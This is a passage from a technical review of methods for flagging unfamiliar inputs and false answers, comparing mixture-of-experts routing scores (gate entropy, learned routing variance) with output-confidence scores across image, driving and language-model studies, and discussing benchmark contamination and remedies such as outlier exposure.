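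Sigmoid gates look more promising because they can all be low at once. OLMo-core offers them as an alternative to softmax, but its option to rescale the selected gates brings back most of the original problem. With two experts running and weights rescaled to sum to one, logits of 4 and 1 give 0.57 and 0.43, while −6 and −9 give 0.95 and 0.05. For very negative logits, the sigmoid is almost equal to the exponential, so the rescaled gates behave like a softmax and the task loss barely constrains the gates' overall level before rescaling. Sigmoids were also adopted for a different reason. *Rethinking Gating Mechanism in Sparse MoE* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of a loss-free balancing method chose the sigmoid because it performed slightly better than softmax.

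*Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* removes the central router and gives each expert its own activation, so a token that activates hardly any experts could indicate that none of them fits. But the training losses encourage even activation across tokens as well as across experts, which tends to weaken this signal.

### A gate trained on confidence

Zheng and colleagues gave the sigmoid a target with an absolute meaning. They study systems that combine several kinds of data, some of which are often missing. A common remedy is to estimate the missing data from what is available, for instance a text representation from an image. The router may then send the estimated text to an image expert. Because a softmax gate's weights must sum to one, it can give an expert a high weight even when that expert's input is unreliable.

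In their system, ConfSMoE, each expert has a small network that reads the token and outputs a confidence cᵢ between 0 and 1. Training adds a penalty to the usual task loss:

penalty = average of (cᵢ − p)² over the experts that ran

Here p is the probability that the whole model assigns to the correct label. The confidences then replace the softmax weights when the layer combines the experts' outputs. They don't have to sum to one, so they can all be low when the model predicts that it will do badly on an input.

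The researchers compared this gate with several others in the same system. The tasks included predicting from hospital records whether an intensive care patient would die, and classifying sentiment from video, audio and text with half of the data missing.

| Gate | Hospital records: F1 | Hospital records: AUROC | Sentiment: F1 | Sentiment: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 48.3 | 85.1 | 42.3 | 68.0 |
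| Softmax with load-balancing loss | 51.7 | 86.0 | 42.4 | 67.4 |
| Confidence-guided gate | 53.4 | 87.1 | 44.3 | 70.4 |

F1 combines the precision and recall of the predictions. AUROC, given here from 0 to 100, measures how well the model ranks patients or clips for its task, not how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. The gains over softmax are moderate but appear on both tasks. Zheng and colleagues attribute them partly to a conflict between the load-balancing loss and the softmax. They assume that any such loss flattens the weights of each input. The example of four sharply routed inputs contradicts this assumption, but the measured gains do not depend on it.

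The experiments show that the confidences make good mixing weights, but they do not test whether a low confidence identifies an input the system will get wrong. The training target also limits what the confidences can reveal about coverage, because every expert that runs on an input has to predict the same p, whether or not it helped. To find coverage gaps, a builder would have to train each cᵢ to predict whether module i alone answers correctly, which means running every module on a labelled sample that includes inputs none of them can handle.

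## Testing routing scores on unfamiliar inputs

Many modular systems can provide a top gate weight or a routing entropy without retraining. These scores only compare modules with each other, so they cannot show that every module fits an input badly. They could still help detect unfamiliar inputs if several modules tended to score about equally on them. Training does not guarantee this, so it has to be tested. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 did so, with AUROCs ranging from 0.33, which is well below chance, to above 0.99.

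### Road scenes

The best result comes from a model for self-driving cars that assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. In *Unseen Data Detection using Routing Entropy in Mixture-of-Experts for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lee, Shin and Park (2026) modified a standard design called Mask2Former by giving its last decoder layer eight experts, two of which run at a time. They trained the model on 20,000 daytime images from a driving simulator, then tested it on night scenes, dense fog, blurred images, images with random black pixels, and real photographs. For each image, they averaged the entropies of the layer's many routing decisions into one score.

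The table compares this score with prediction entropy (the entropy of the model's output class probabilities) and with the sum of the two scores. Each cell gives FPR95 (lower is better), then AUROC.

| Unfamiliar images | Prediction entropy | Routing entropy | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 38.9%, 0.860 | 7.4%, 0.984 | 3.0%, 0.995 |
| Fog | 12.2%, 0.956 | 31.7%, 0.792 | 15.2%, 0.936 |
| Blur | 51.0%, 0.807 | 39.8%, 0.805 | 27.3%, 0.891 |
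| Black pixels | 69.2%, 0.724 | 17.5%, 0.932 | 12.8%, 0.960 |
| Real photographs | 26.3%, 0.897 | 2.3%, 0.996 | 0.0%, above 0.999 |

Prediction entropy failed to flag 26.3% of the real photographs, while routing entropy missed only 2.3%. Routing entropy was also far better on night images and images with black pixels, but clearly worse on foggy ones.

At the threshold used for FPR95, routing entropy rejects 68.3% of the foggy images. Each rejected image scores higher than at least 95% of the clear images, so together they contribute at least 0.65 to the AUROC of 0.79. The other 31.7% contribute at most 0.14, so they score higher than a random clear image only 34% to 45% of the time. Routing therefore tended to be more decisive on nearly a third of the foggy images than on clear ones. Moving the threshold would not help much with these images, because by this score they look more familiar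 than the training data.

Lee and colleagues did not determine the cause. One possibility is that fog hides distant objects and smooths out texture, so that much of the image resembles the plain road and sky that the router saw often in training. They also did not report how well the model segmented the unfamiliar images, so the test does not show whether the flagged images were the ones the model segmented poorly.

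Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, also worked with road scenes but found that gate entropy was almost the same on familiar and unfamiliar images. Their system combines two complete segmentation models, one trained on highway images and one on urban images. The researchers froze both models and trained a gate to weight their outputs. They tested it on 2,842 highway and urban images and on 1,421 images from a set labelled "ambiguous", whose scenes were missing from the training data.

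This is surprising because a relative score should easily detect an ambiguous scene, where the gate only has to give two experts similar weights. But a gate that has learned only to tell highways from towns may rely on a few cues, such as crash barriers or parked cars, and an ambiguous scene can contain strong cues of one type. The evidence is also indirect, because Pavlitska and colleagues compared gate entropies through calibration errors and reported no AUROC. They could therefore have missed a moderate difference in how the entropies rank images.

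The same experiments give some support to using disagreement between experts instead. The researchers measured how far each expert's prediction was from the combined one. This score had the worst calibration of those they computed from the experts' outputs. But when they degraded the test images with 19 kinds of corruption, it was the best of these scores at marking regions the model got wrong as uncertain and regions it got right as certain.

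### Gate weight against output confidence

In a comparison on CIFAR-10, a routing score was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than an ordinary classifier's softmax confidence (Ray, 2026, *Don't Collapse Your Features*). Ray put five small experts on top of a shared image network, with a gate that blends all five, and scored each image's unfamiliarity as one minus the highest gate weight. This score had an average AUROC of 0.70 over three kinds of unfamiliar image, compared with 0.87 for softmax confidence.

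The gate did worst on photographs of new object classes, with an AUROC of 0.64 compared with 0.83 for softmax confidence. The figures were 0.72 and 0.86 on pictures of house numbers, and 0.75 and 0.91 on random noise. An AUROC of 0.75 on noise means that when a noise image is paired with a photograph of the kind the gate was trained on, the noise image gets the higher routing score a quarter of the time.

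The exact gap is unreliable for several reasons. The two scores come from separately trained networks, each trained only once, so differences between the networks may account for some of the gap. Ray does not report the softmax confidence of the network with the experts, which would have been the fairer comparison. Another baseline, the Mahalanobis distance (the distance to the nearest class centre, adjusted for the spread of the features), averaged only 0.68, while a nearest-neighbour distance on the same kind of features reached 0.90. Such a large difference suggests a problem with the features or the implementation. Ray also misreads one of the paper's tables. Ray writes that detection of house numbers fell from 0.916 to 0.891 after leaving them out of the data for tuning the detector, but the table shows a rise to 0.922.

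The plain classifier was slightly less accurate than the network with experts (87.1% versus 88.4%), so accuracy does not explain why it was better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. A more likely explanation is that the five experts share all their features and learn together, and nothing makes each one specialize in a particular kind of image. The gate can then split its weight among them for reasons that have little to do with whether an input is familiar.

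### Separating question sets in language models

Li and Wicker tested routing scores in three open language models: Granite, with 40 experts per layer, Qwen1.5-MoE, with 60, and DeepSeek-MoE, with 64. They adapted each model to OpenBookQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about everyday science. They then measured how well each score separated these questions from those in four other collections. They read the scores at the last token before the answer and averaged them over ten layers. These are the AUROCs for Granite:

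| Score | Easy school science | Hard school science | Medicine | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate entropy, standard router | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.679 | 0.683 | 0.652 |
| Variance of logits under dropout | 0.610 | 0.677 | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.717 |
| Learned variance of logits | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.844 | 0.834 | 0.749 |
| Learned temperature | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.512 | 0.523 | 0.509 |
| Gate entropy after dividing by that temperature | 0.621 | 0.693 | 0.834 | 0.824 | 0.743 |

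The other two models gave similar results. Standard gate entropy averaged 0.677 on Qwen and 0.637 on DeepSeek, and the learned variance averaged 0.773 on Qwen and 0.733 on DeepSeek.

The learned variance comes from a method called variational routing, which replaces the fixed routing logits with a probability distribution. A small extra network reads the hidden state and produces a correction Δμ to the ordinary logits l, and a triangular matrix L that controls how much the logits vary and which of them vary together. The router can then draw random logits:

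sampled logits = l + Δμ + Lε, where ε is a vector of independent standard normal numbers

When the model answers a question, the router draws 35 such sets, averages their gate weights and runs the experts with the highest averages. The uncertainty score is the total variance of the logits, which equals the sum of the squared entries of L.

The original router and the experts stay frozen while the extra network trains on two competing terms. The task loss favours a small variance wherever random routing would spoil the answer. A penalty pulls the distribution towards the original logits with a variance of 1 each:

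penalty = β · ½ · (total variance + ‖Δμ‖² − N − ln |Σ|), with Σ = LLᵀ

N is the number of experts, |Σ| is the determinant of Σ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a logit is independent of the others and has no correction, reducing its variance from 1 to 0.25 adds a penalty of 0.32β. The network therefore reduces the variance only where this improves the answer enough to outweigh the penalty. It may not have learned to do so on an unfamiliar token, which would leave the variance high. But the variance can also stay high on familiar tokens where the choice of experts hardly matters, and nothing in training makes it rise on new inputs.

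Li and Wicker say this score does better because it captures correlations between experts. However, the total variance is just the sum of the individual logits' variances, which doesn't include correlations. A simpler version of the method, which treats the logits as independent, scored 0.737 on Granite, so modelling the correlations contributed little. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the router on repeated passes to measure how much the logits change, scored 0.717. Most of the improvement over gate entropy seems to come from measuring the spread of the logits at all.

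A second version of the method learns a temperature T for each token. The router divides its logits by T and samples experts according to the resulting weights. Training adds −β ln T to the loss, which favors a high T unless the sampling harms the answer. T alone separated the question sets no better than chance, even though a high T should mark tokens on which the router is unsure.

This is probably because a temperature means little without the logits it divides. Logits of 4, 1, 0 and 0 with T = 1 give exactly the same weights as logits of 8, 2, 0 and 0 with T = 2. When a token's logits are widely spaced, a high temperature can have little effect on which experts run, so T may be high even where routing confidence is high. The entropy of the divided logits reflects both the logits and the temperature, and it did about as well as the learned variance. Li and Wicker give much the same explanation,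 and also warn that the temperature can collapse during training if its starting values are poor.

Both versions help mainly when the subject changes completely. On easy school science, which is close to the training questions, the learned variance scored 0.609 and ordinary gate entropy 0.612. The comparison omits output confidence, so the probability the model gives its chosen answer might have done as well. The learned-variance router also lowered accuracy when Li and Wicker trained and tested Granite on medical questions, from 55.0% with the standard router to 49.4%.

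The test measures how well a score separates questions by the collection they came from, not by whether the model can answer them. With its standard router, Granite answered 74.6% of the 500 OpenBookQA test questions correctly. A detector with a perfect AUROC in this test could accept all 500, including the about 127 that Granite got wrong, and flag every legal question, including those it answered correctly.

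### How noise changes the chosen experts

Li and Wicker also tested how stable routing is by adding random noise to the token vectors just before a layer's attention step and comparing the experts the router chose with and without the noise. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. In Granite, which runs eight experts per token, similarity was 0.946 at the lowest noise level (0.001), 0.650 at 0.005 and 0.422 at 0.01. These values correspond to about 7.8, 6.3 and 4.7 of the eight experts staying the same. With the learned-variance router, similarity at the highest noise level was 0.702, or about 6.6 experts.

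Li and Wicker define the noise level as a fraction of the average length of a token vector, but they apply noise of that size to each of the vector's 1,536 numbers, so the total noise is larger than the stated level. At a level of 0.01, the noise vector is about 0.01 × √1536 = 0.39 times as long as an average token vector. This is a substantial disturbance, so it is not very surprising that the router responds to it. At 0.001, the noise is about 4% of the vector's length, and the router still chooses almost all the same experts.

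The experiment may understate the problem because the researchers disturbed one layer at a time to keep the effects from building up. In normal use, a disturbance at the input passes through every router in turn. Li argues in the earlier thesis that a bad choice in an early layer spoils the representation that all later layers receive.

This instability would add more noise to a detector that looks for unusual combinations of experts than to one based on entropy. When the eighth and ninth experts have nearly equal logits, a tiny change can swap their ranks while barely affecting the entropy. Chen and colleagues showed that such near-ties are common in large routers.

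Stability also differed between layers. In Granite, the most sensitive layers were the first two and several groups further up, including the last four. Li and Wicker placed their method in the ten most sensitive layers. When they used the learned variance to separate law questions, the AUROC was 0.834 with this placement, compared with 0.698 in the first ten layers, 0.736 in the middle ten and 0.792 in the last ten. Choosing a layer for convenience could reduce detection accuracy more than the choice of formula does.

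### Detecting false answers

A routing score might also help catch errors directly, whether or not the input is familiar. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) tested this in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, using two open language models: OLMoE, with 64 experts per layer, and Gemma 4, with 128 experts plus one that is always active. The models answered questions from five collections, including 365 questions about news from the first half of 2026. Another language model, GLM-5.1, labelled each answer and marked any hallucinations, meaning parts that were false or unsupported.

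Router entropy alone detected hallucinated answers with an AUROC of 0.565 on OLMoE and 0.327 on Gemma 4. These are best-case figures, because Fonseca and colleagues used the way of combining tokens that worked best for each score. The OLMoE result is barely better than guessing. On Gemma 4, the score usually ranked answers in the wrong order. In about two thirds of the pairs of one sound and one hallucinated answer, the sound answer had the higher entropy, which was treated as a sign of hallucination.

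A score that is reliably wrong can still be useful if it is reversed. Treating low entropy as suspicious would give an AUROC of 0.673 on Gemma, but only 0.435 on OLMoE. A builder cannot tell from the formula or the architecture which direction applies to a new model, and needs labelled answers from that model to find out. An operator who blocks high-entropy answers without this check could end up stopping mostly good ones.

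Testing on one kind of question may not be enough either. Fonseca and colleagues report results by dataset for another common score, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. On OLMoE, its AUROC was 0.768 for SQuAD, where questions come with a passage of text, and 0.191 for TruthfulQA, which is about common misconceptions. Chance level is 0.5, so a builder who used SQuAD to decide whether high or low entropy should trigger a warning would have chosen the wrong direction for TruthfulQA. Other routing signals also reversed direction between the two models. For example, the similarity between the outputs of the active experts had an AUROC of 0.397 on OLMoE and 0.717 on Gemma.

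### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design, and the differences make a single verdict on routing scores impossible.

| Study | Experts | Reading of the score | Event to detect | AUROC of the routing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 8, in one layer | Last decoder layer, averaged over the image | Changed lighting, weather or image quality; real photographs | 0.79 to above 0.99 |
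| Pavlitska and colleagues | 2 complete models, for highways and towns | One gate for the system | Road scenes missing from training | Not reported; almost no difference |
| Ray | 5 small networks on shared features | One gate near the output | New kinds of image, random noise | 0.70 on average |
| Li and Wicker | 40 to 64 per layer | One token, averaged over ten layers | Questions from other collections | 0.64 to 0.68 for entropy; 0.73 to 0.77 for learned variance |
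| Fonseca and colleagues | 64 or 128 per layer | Combined over the tokens of the answer | False or unsupported answers | 0.57 and 0.33 |

Averaging may explain much of the gap between the driving model and the language models, because Lee and colleagues averaged over the many routing decisions in a whole image, whereas Li and Wicker used one token. Suppose an unfamiliar input raises the entropy of each decision by a fifth of its standard deviation, and the entropies are normally distributed. A single decision then gives an AUROC of 0.56, while the average of 100 independent decisions gives 0.92. The real gain is smaller because decisions within one image are not independent. Averaging a weak per-token score over the whole input is still worth trying before abandoning the score.

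However, averaging can strengthen a small, consistent shift in the wrong direction as well as a useful one. On Gemma 4, router entropy had an AUROC of 0.446 for individual tokens, only slightly below chance, and 0.327 for whole answers.

How well routing scores detect unfamiliar inputs also depends on the type of shift. In these studies, they did worse on subtler changes. Nightfall, black pixels and the change from simulated to real images alter nearly every part of a picture, so they can affect almost every routing decision, while a new object class or subject leaves most of the input looking ordinary. Ray's gate detected house numbers and noise better than new object classes, and Granite's gate entropy detected medicine and law better than school science. Fog is an exception because it often made routing more decisive, even though it also affects most of the image.

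In these results, more specialized experts did not give a more informative gate. The two experts of Pavlitska and colleagues were the most clearly specialized, yet their gate entropy barely changed on new scenes. A gate learns where the border between its experts lies, and an input far from all the training data can still lie well to one side of that border. The number of experts does not explain the pattern either, since the best result came from eight experts and the worst from 128. Pavlitska and colleagues also built systems of two, five and ten experts, where the experts differed only in their starting weights. Adding experts did not consistently improve calibration, although they tested this on scores from the experts' outputs and not on gate entropy.

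Finally, four of the studies test whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, while Fonseca and colleagues test whether an answer is false. Gemma may route an unfamiliar question unusually and still answer it correctly, particularly when the prompt includes a passage containing the answer. So router entropy's failure to detect false answers doesn't contradict its success in detecting real photographs. None of the five studies measured coverage gaps, because none ran every module on each input to see whether any could handle it.

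### Combining routing and output scores

Routing entropy can improve a detector even when it is no better than output confidence, provided the two fail on different inputs. Lee and colleagues added routing entropy to prediction entropy. On blurred images, each score had an AUROC of about 0.81, and their sum reached 0.891. Two equally good, normally distributed scores with no correlation would reach 0.889 when added, so on blur the two scores combined almost as if they were independent. Adding two output scores, prediction entropy and the highest softmax probability, reached only 0.810 on the same images.

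On foggy images, the sum of routing entropy and prediction entropy did worse than prediction entropy alone. AUROC fell from 0.956 to 0.936, and the share of foggy images that the detector accepted rose from 12.2% to 15.2%. In a sum, a misleadingly low routing entropy can offset a high prediction entropy. How much each score contributes also depends on its scale, which is partly determined by the number of experts for routing entropy and the number of classes for prediction entropy. Dividing each score by its standard deviation on familiar inputs would correct for the difference in scale, but a low routing entropy could still offset a high prediction entropy.

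Another rule flags an input when either score is too high. If each threshold accepts 97.5% of familiar inputs, the two together accept at least 95%, and an image flagged by the output score stays flagged even when the router is decisive. However, each threshold is higher than one that accepts 95% by itself, so the rule misses some inputs that are moderately unusual on both scores. Lee and colleagues did not test this rule, but a builder can try it on their kind of data with no new training.

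With labelled examples, a classifier can learn how to combine the signals, including whether a high or low value of each one indicates a hallucination. Fonseca and colleagues trained one on router entropy, expert outputs, the pattern of expert use over the answer, hidden states and attention. These inputs came to 1,360 numbers per token for OLMoE and 4,470 for Gemma 4. The version based on decision trees detected answers containing hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.882 on OLMoE and 0.912 on Gemma, compared with 0.565 and 0.327 for router entropy alone. The training questions dated from 2024 and 2025, and the detector also worked on the news questions from 2026 and on four collections it had not trained on.

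Routing signals account for only part of the full classifier's performance. HaluNet, a trained detector that uses output probabilities and hidden states but no routing information, scored 0.851 and 0.901 in the same test. On Gemma, the entropy of expert use, a routing signal that measures how evenly the model has spread its work over the experts so far in the answer, scored 0.884 by itself, close to the full classifier. On OLMoE, it scored only 0.613. The type of classifier also made a large difference. A small transformer trained on the same signals from OLMoE scored just 0.610.

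The combined detector also takes more time and work than reading a routing score from a log. Collecting all the signals and running the classifier took about three times as long as generating the answer normally, mostly because the system has to save and process each expert's output. Individual signals can also reverse direction from one model to another, so a team that replaces its language model has to label new answers and retrain the detector.

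## Testing output confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Output confidence is available even when a model has no router, and researchers have tested it on unfamiliar inputs since 2016. Far more evidence exists on output confidence than on routing scores, mostly from image classifiers. These have a fixed list of classes, so it is easy to collect pictures that belong to none of them.

### The highest softmax probability

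Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the highest softmax probability is a poor measure of confidence but a useful way to rank inputs. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. Real digits usually scored even higher, so the AUROC for separating them from the noise was still 0.90. A fixed cutoff of 90% would have accepted much of the noise, but a threshold based on the scores of real digits could have rejected a good part of it.

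The confidence score worked best on inputs very unlike the training data. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.95 on photographs of scenes and 0.97 on noise. For a text classifier trained on 15 newsgroup subjects, it was only 0.75 on five other subjects. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper articles, it was 0.80 on tweets and 0.61 on weblogs, which read more like newspaper prose than tweets do.

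Many newer scores beat this baseline on average but not on every dataset. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists results for ten established scores on five image datasets that researchers commonly pair with ImageNet. The table gives AUROCs for six of them. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing energy (the log-sum-exp of the logits), and ViM combines features with logits.

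| Score | SSB-hard (similar new classes) | Textures | iNaturalist | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.721 | 0.824 | 0.884 | 0.816 |
| Largest logit | 0.725 | 0.884 | 0.912 | 0.843 |
| Energy | 0.721 | 0.887 | 0.906 | 0.840 |
| ReAct | 0.730 | 0.928 | 0.963 | 0.872 |
| ViM | 0.655 | 0.980 | 0.896 | 0.844 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.485 | 0.898 | 0.637 | 0.667 |

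On SSB-hard, the best of the ten scores beats the highest softmax probability by less than 0.01. ViM is far ahead on Textures but clearly behind on SSB-hard, so a builder would need to know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect before choosing it.

The ranking also changes with the classifier. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports that, for a network called ConvNeXt-B, energy averaged 0.526 on three collections of clearly different images, barely above chance, while the highest softmax probability averaged 0.823. Energy may have failed because it measures the overall level of the logits, which softmax training does not constrain. GEN, a score that uses the whole list of class probabilities, reached 0.900.

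Larger comparisons had similar results. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared nearly 40 methods on ImageNet and found no single best method. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested nine scores on 13 network designs and found that many modern scores have no practical benefit for detecting new classes or catching errors. These scores responded more strongly to familiar objects in an unusual style than to new objects. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested eleven methods and found that only a relative version of the Mahalanobis distance and scores based on cosine similarity improved on the baseline fairly consistently.

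The baseline improves as the classifier does. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that its FPR95 fell roughly in line with rising accuracy. It also handles some trivial inputs that more elaborate scores get wrong. With a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet, both ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black, white or grey image as familiar, while the highest softmax probability accepted none. A broken camera could easily produce such images. However, the baseline accepted 60.5% of the images in another synthetic test, so it is not reliable on all simple inputs.

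### Uncertainty about the label

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to all these scores in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, an extended version of their ICML 2025 position paper. They argue that a classifier's confidence measures how sure it is about which of its labels to choose, whereas a detector has to establish whether the input belongs to any of them. Their main example is a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs, which may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the airplane has a feature that separates the two animals.

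The arithmetic of a two-class softmax shows why. If h is the vector of features that the last layer receives, and each class has a weight vector w, then, ignoring constant terms:

P(cat) = σ((w_cat − w_dog) · h)

Only the part of h that lies along the difference between the two weight vectors affects the result. A cat for which the product is 4 gets a probability of 0.982, and so does an airplane with the same product, even if its other features barely resemble a cat's. If the airplane lies further out in the same direction, with a product of 8, the probability rises to 0.9997.

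Li and colleagues reproduced this failure with a small network trained on cars and trucks. When they showed it dogs, it confidently labelled them as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks. Looking at the features instead of the output doesn't necessarily help. A larger network that had learned to separate airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, because nothing in its training rewarded telling them apart. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

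The opposite failure is low confidence on a familiar input. A photograph of a desk may show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, all ImageNet classes, and a good classifier may split its probability among them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to select ImageNet images with several valid labels, and tried to separate these from images of new classes in the ImageNet-OOD collection. The AUROC was only about 0.6, so a detector set to catch most new classes would also wrongly flag many ordinary photographs that show several objects.

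Li and colleagues then measured FPR95 for 14 image models on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. Using the highest softmax probability, the models accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average. With the largest logit, energy or entropy, they also accepted more than 60%. *Exploiting Local Flatness* and *Don't Replace, Complement* both report that the highest softmax probability accepted about 43% of iNaturalist images, compared with over 60% for most of Li and colleagues' models. The classifiers differ, and the studies may have used different subsets of iNaturalist, so the 66.5% average is only a rough guide.

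The language experiment used a BART model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96.3% accurate on its own test data. On SNLI, a similar dataset built from image captions, FPR95 was between 0.950 and 0.957 for all four scores. Random scores would give 0.95, so confidence did not help identify which dataset a pair of sentences came from.

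But SNLI uses the same three labels for the same task. If BART answers most of these pairs correctly, accepting them is right, and the result is weak evidence about coverage gaps. QNLI is a better test because its task is different, pairing questions with sentences from Wikipedia. FPR95 on QNLI was 0.83 to 0.88 in the paper's table but above 0.92 in its text.

### Test images that were familiar after all

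Some benchmark images labeled as unfamiliar contain objects from familiar classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the common test collections for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They found such objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures, but only 4.9% from OpenImage-O and 2.5% from a selection of iNaturalist plants.

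This contamination penalizes good detectors. A perfect detector that accepts 95% of familiar images would accept about 54% of Species, and the benchmark would count these as misses. In one photograph labelled as a flying fox, a strong model recognized oranges in the background and was penalized for its confidence. A weaker model mistook the picture for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that the benchmark counted this as a success. After the researchers removed contaminated images from Species, FPR95 improved by 25.6% for the highest softmax probability and 33.2% for the Mahalanobis distance, so the contamination had also hidden part of the difference between the two scores.

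A very low error rate on a contaminated collection can be misleading too. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 scores on EVA02-L, a strong classifier. The best score accepted only 25.3% of Places. If 59.5% of the collection shows familiar objects, that detector rejected more than half of the images containing them, although its threshold was supposed to reject only 5% of familiar images. It may have responded to the main subject of each picture, or to a general difference in appearance between Places and ImageNet.

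Contamination weakens some of Li and colleagues' evidence. They use the "striped" class of Textures to show that classifiers are confident about unfamiliar images, but Bitterwolf and colleagues note that images in this class often show zebras, which are also an ImageNet class. The 14 models accepted an average of about 60% of all Textures images. If a quarter of the dataset were familiar and the models accepted 95% of that quarter, they would still have accepted about 48% of the rest. Acceptance rates were higher on ImageNet-OOD, whose creators inspected every image for ImageNet objects, so contamination can't explain the main result.

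To provide a clean test, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 5,879 images in 64 new classes one by one and released them as NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". Results vary widely between these classes, which an average does not show. The best combination of model and score accepted as familiar 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the model often mistook for sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. A similar model trained on ImageNet's larger label set, which includes fur seals, identified 92% of those seals correctly. The images therefore contain enough information to recognize the seals, and a network can learn to use it when trained on labels that make the distinction.

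Detectors have since improved a great deal. Rozumnyi and colleagues report a best FPR95 of 16.9% on NINCO with EVA02-L, and 1.2% on the iNaturalist plants. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from choosing the best of 21 scores separately for each collection.

The same study also tested the scores on 655 ImageNet validation images that show an identifiable object from outside the 1,000 classes. It selected them from 2,597 images that an earlier review had not assigned to any class. One picture labelled as an electric ray, for example, shows a fish called a Denison barb. Across eight classifiers, even the best score accepted between 64.4% and 80.2% of the 655 images as familiar. These images are unusually hard, since human labellers had already mistaken each of them for a familiar class. But a working system may well receive such inputs, and a person checking its output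 could make the same mistake.

Contamination can also enter through the data used to fit a detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) traces an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents to the use of memos as the unfamiliar class when both the model and the detector had trained on memos. Removing memos from the training data and retraining the model raised the AUROC to 0.911. A result well below chance is a reason to check for this kind of leak before reversing the score, although some reversals, such as that of router entropy on Gemma 4, occur without one.

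### Remedies and their side effects

Li and colleagues tested several popular ways to make classifiers better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. One is outlier exposure, which adds unrelated examples to training and teaches the model to be uncertain about them:

loss = cross-entropy on familiar inputs + α · cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the predictions on outliers

Training a network on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5 and pictures from other classes as outliers improved detection of most collections of new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced pictures of the familiar classes, such as blurred ones. Training a model to give low confidence on all unusual inputs may remove correct answers as well as wrong ones.

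Suitable outliers can also be hard to collect. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults in industrial machines from sound recordings, and argues that a detector should be able to use however many outliers are available.

Adding an extra "unseen" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on two familiar classes, keyboards and porcupines, and a third class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network assigned bottles and cans to the third class, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. It had learned to use the extra class for things that look like cups and skyscrapers, much as the outlet in the ARGUE detector had learned to recognize noise.

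Bayesian methods and ensembles approach the problem differently. They consider many plausible settings of the model's parameters and measure how much the resulting predictions disagree:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

Suppose two models classify a picture as a cat or a dog. If one gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the other gives "dog" 0.99, their average is 0.5 for each label, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each model's own entropy is 0.056, so the remaining 0.637 is disagreement, or epistemic uncertainty. If both models give each label 0.5, the average has the same entropy but the disagreement is zero. Disagreement therefore separates a picture the models were not trained to handle from one that is ambiguous, which a single softmax cannot do.

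Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though airplanes remain just as unfamiliar to a cat-dog classifier. When they fitted a Bayesian last layer to features from three classes, its detection performance fell towards that of an ordinary classifier as the training set grew. The argument depends on the data determining all the parameters. If the training images never vary in some direction of the feature space, even unlimited data leave the weights in that direction undetermined, and the models' predictions can still differ there. But a new object will cause little disagreement if its features fall where training data are plentiful, as the dogs' features did among the cats'.

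Combining feature and output scores gave mixed results. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to the highest softmax probability helped some models on Textures but did not clearly help on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM did not consistently beat the separate scores either. When the network gives a new object the same features as a familiar one, the logits are also the same, so a combined score cannot distinguish the two objects.

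Larger models and broader pretraining helped more reliably. Across 54 models, the baseline's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose almost linearly with accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%, after which the pretraining data mattered more. AUROC jumped for models trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. These models had probably already been trained on the classes that were meant to be new, so the jump doesn't show how well they would detect classes that are new to them.

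A generative model estimates how likely an input is under the training distribution, but a better estimate can make a worse detector of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues show this with a simple example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs flags values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model whose mean lies far to the left effectively flags the larger values, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. The wrong model does better because the unfamiliar inputs happen to lie on the right, which nobody could learn from familiar data alone.

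### How much of the error is irreducible

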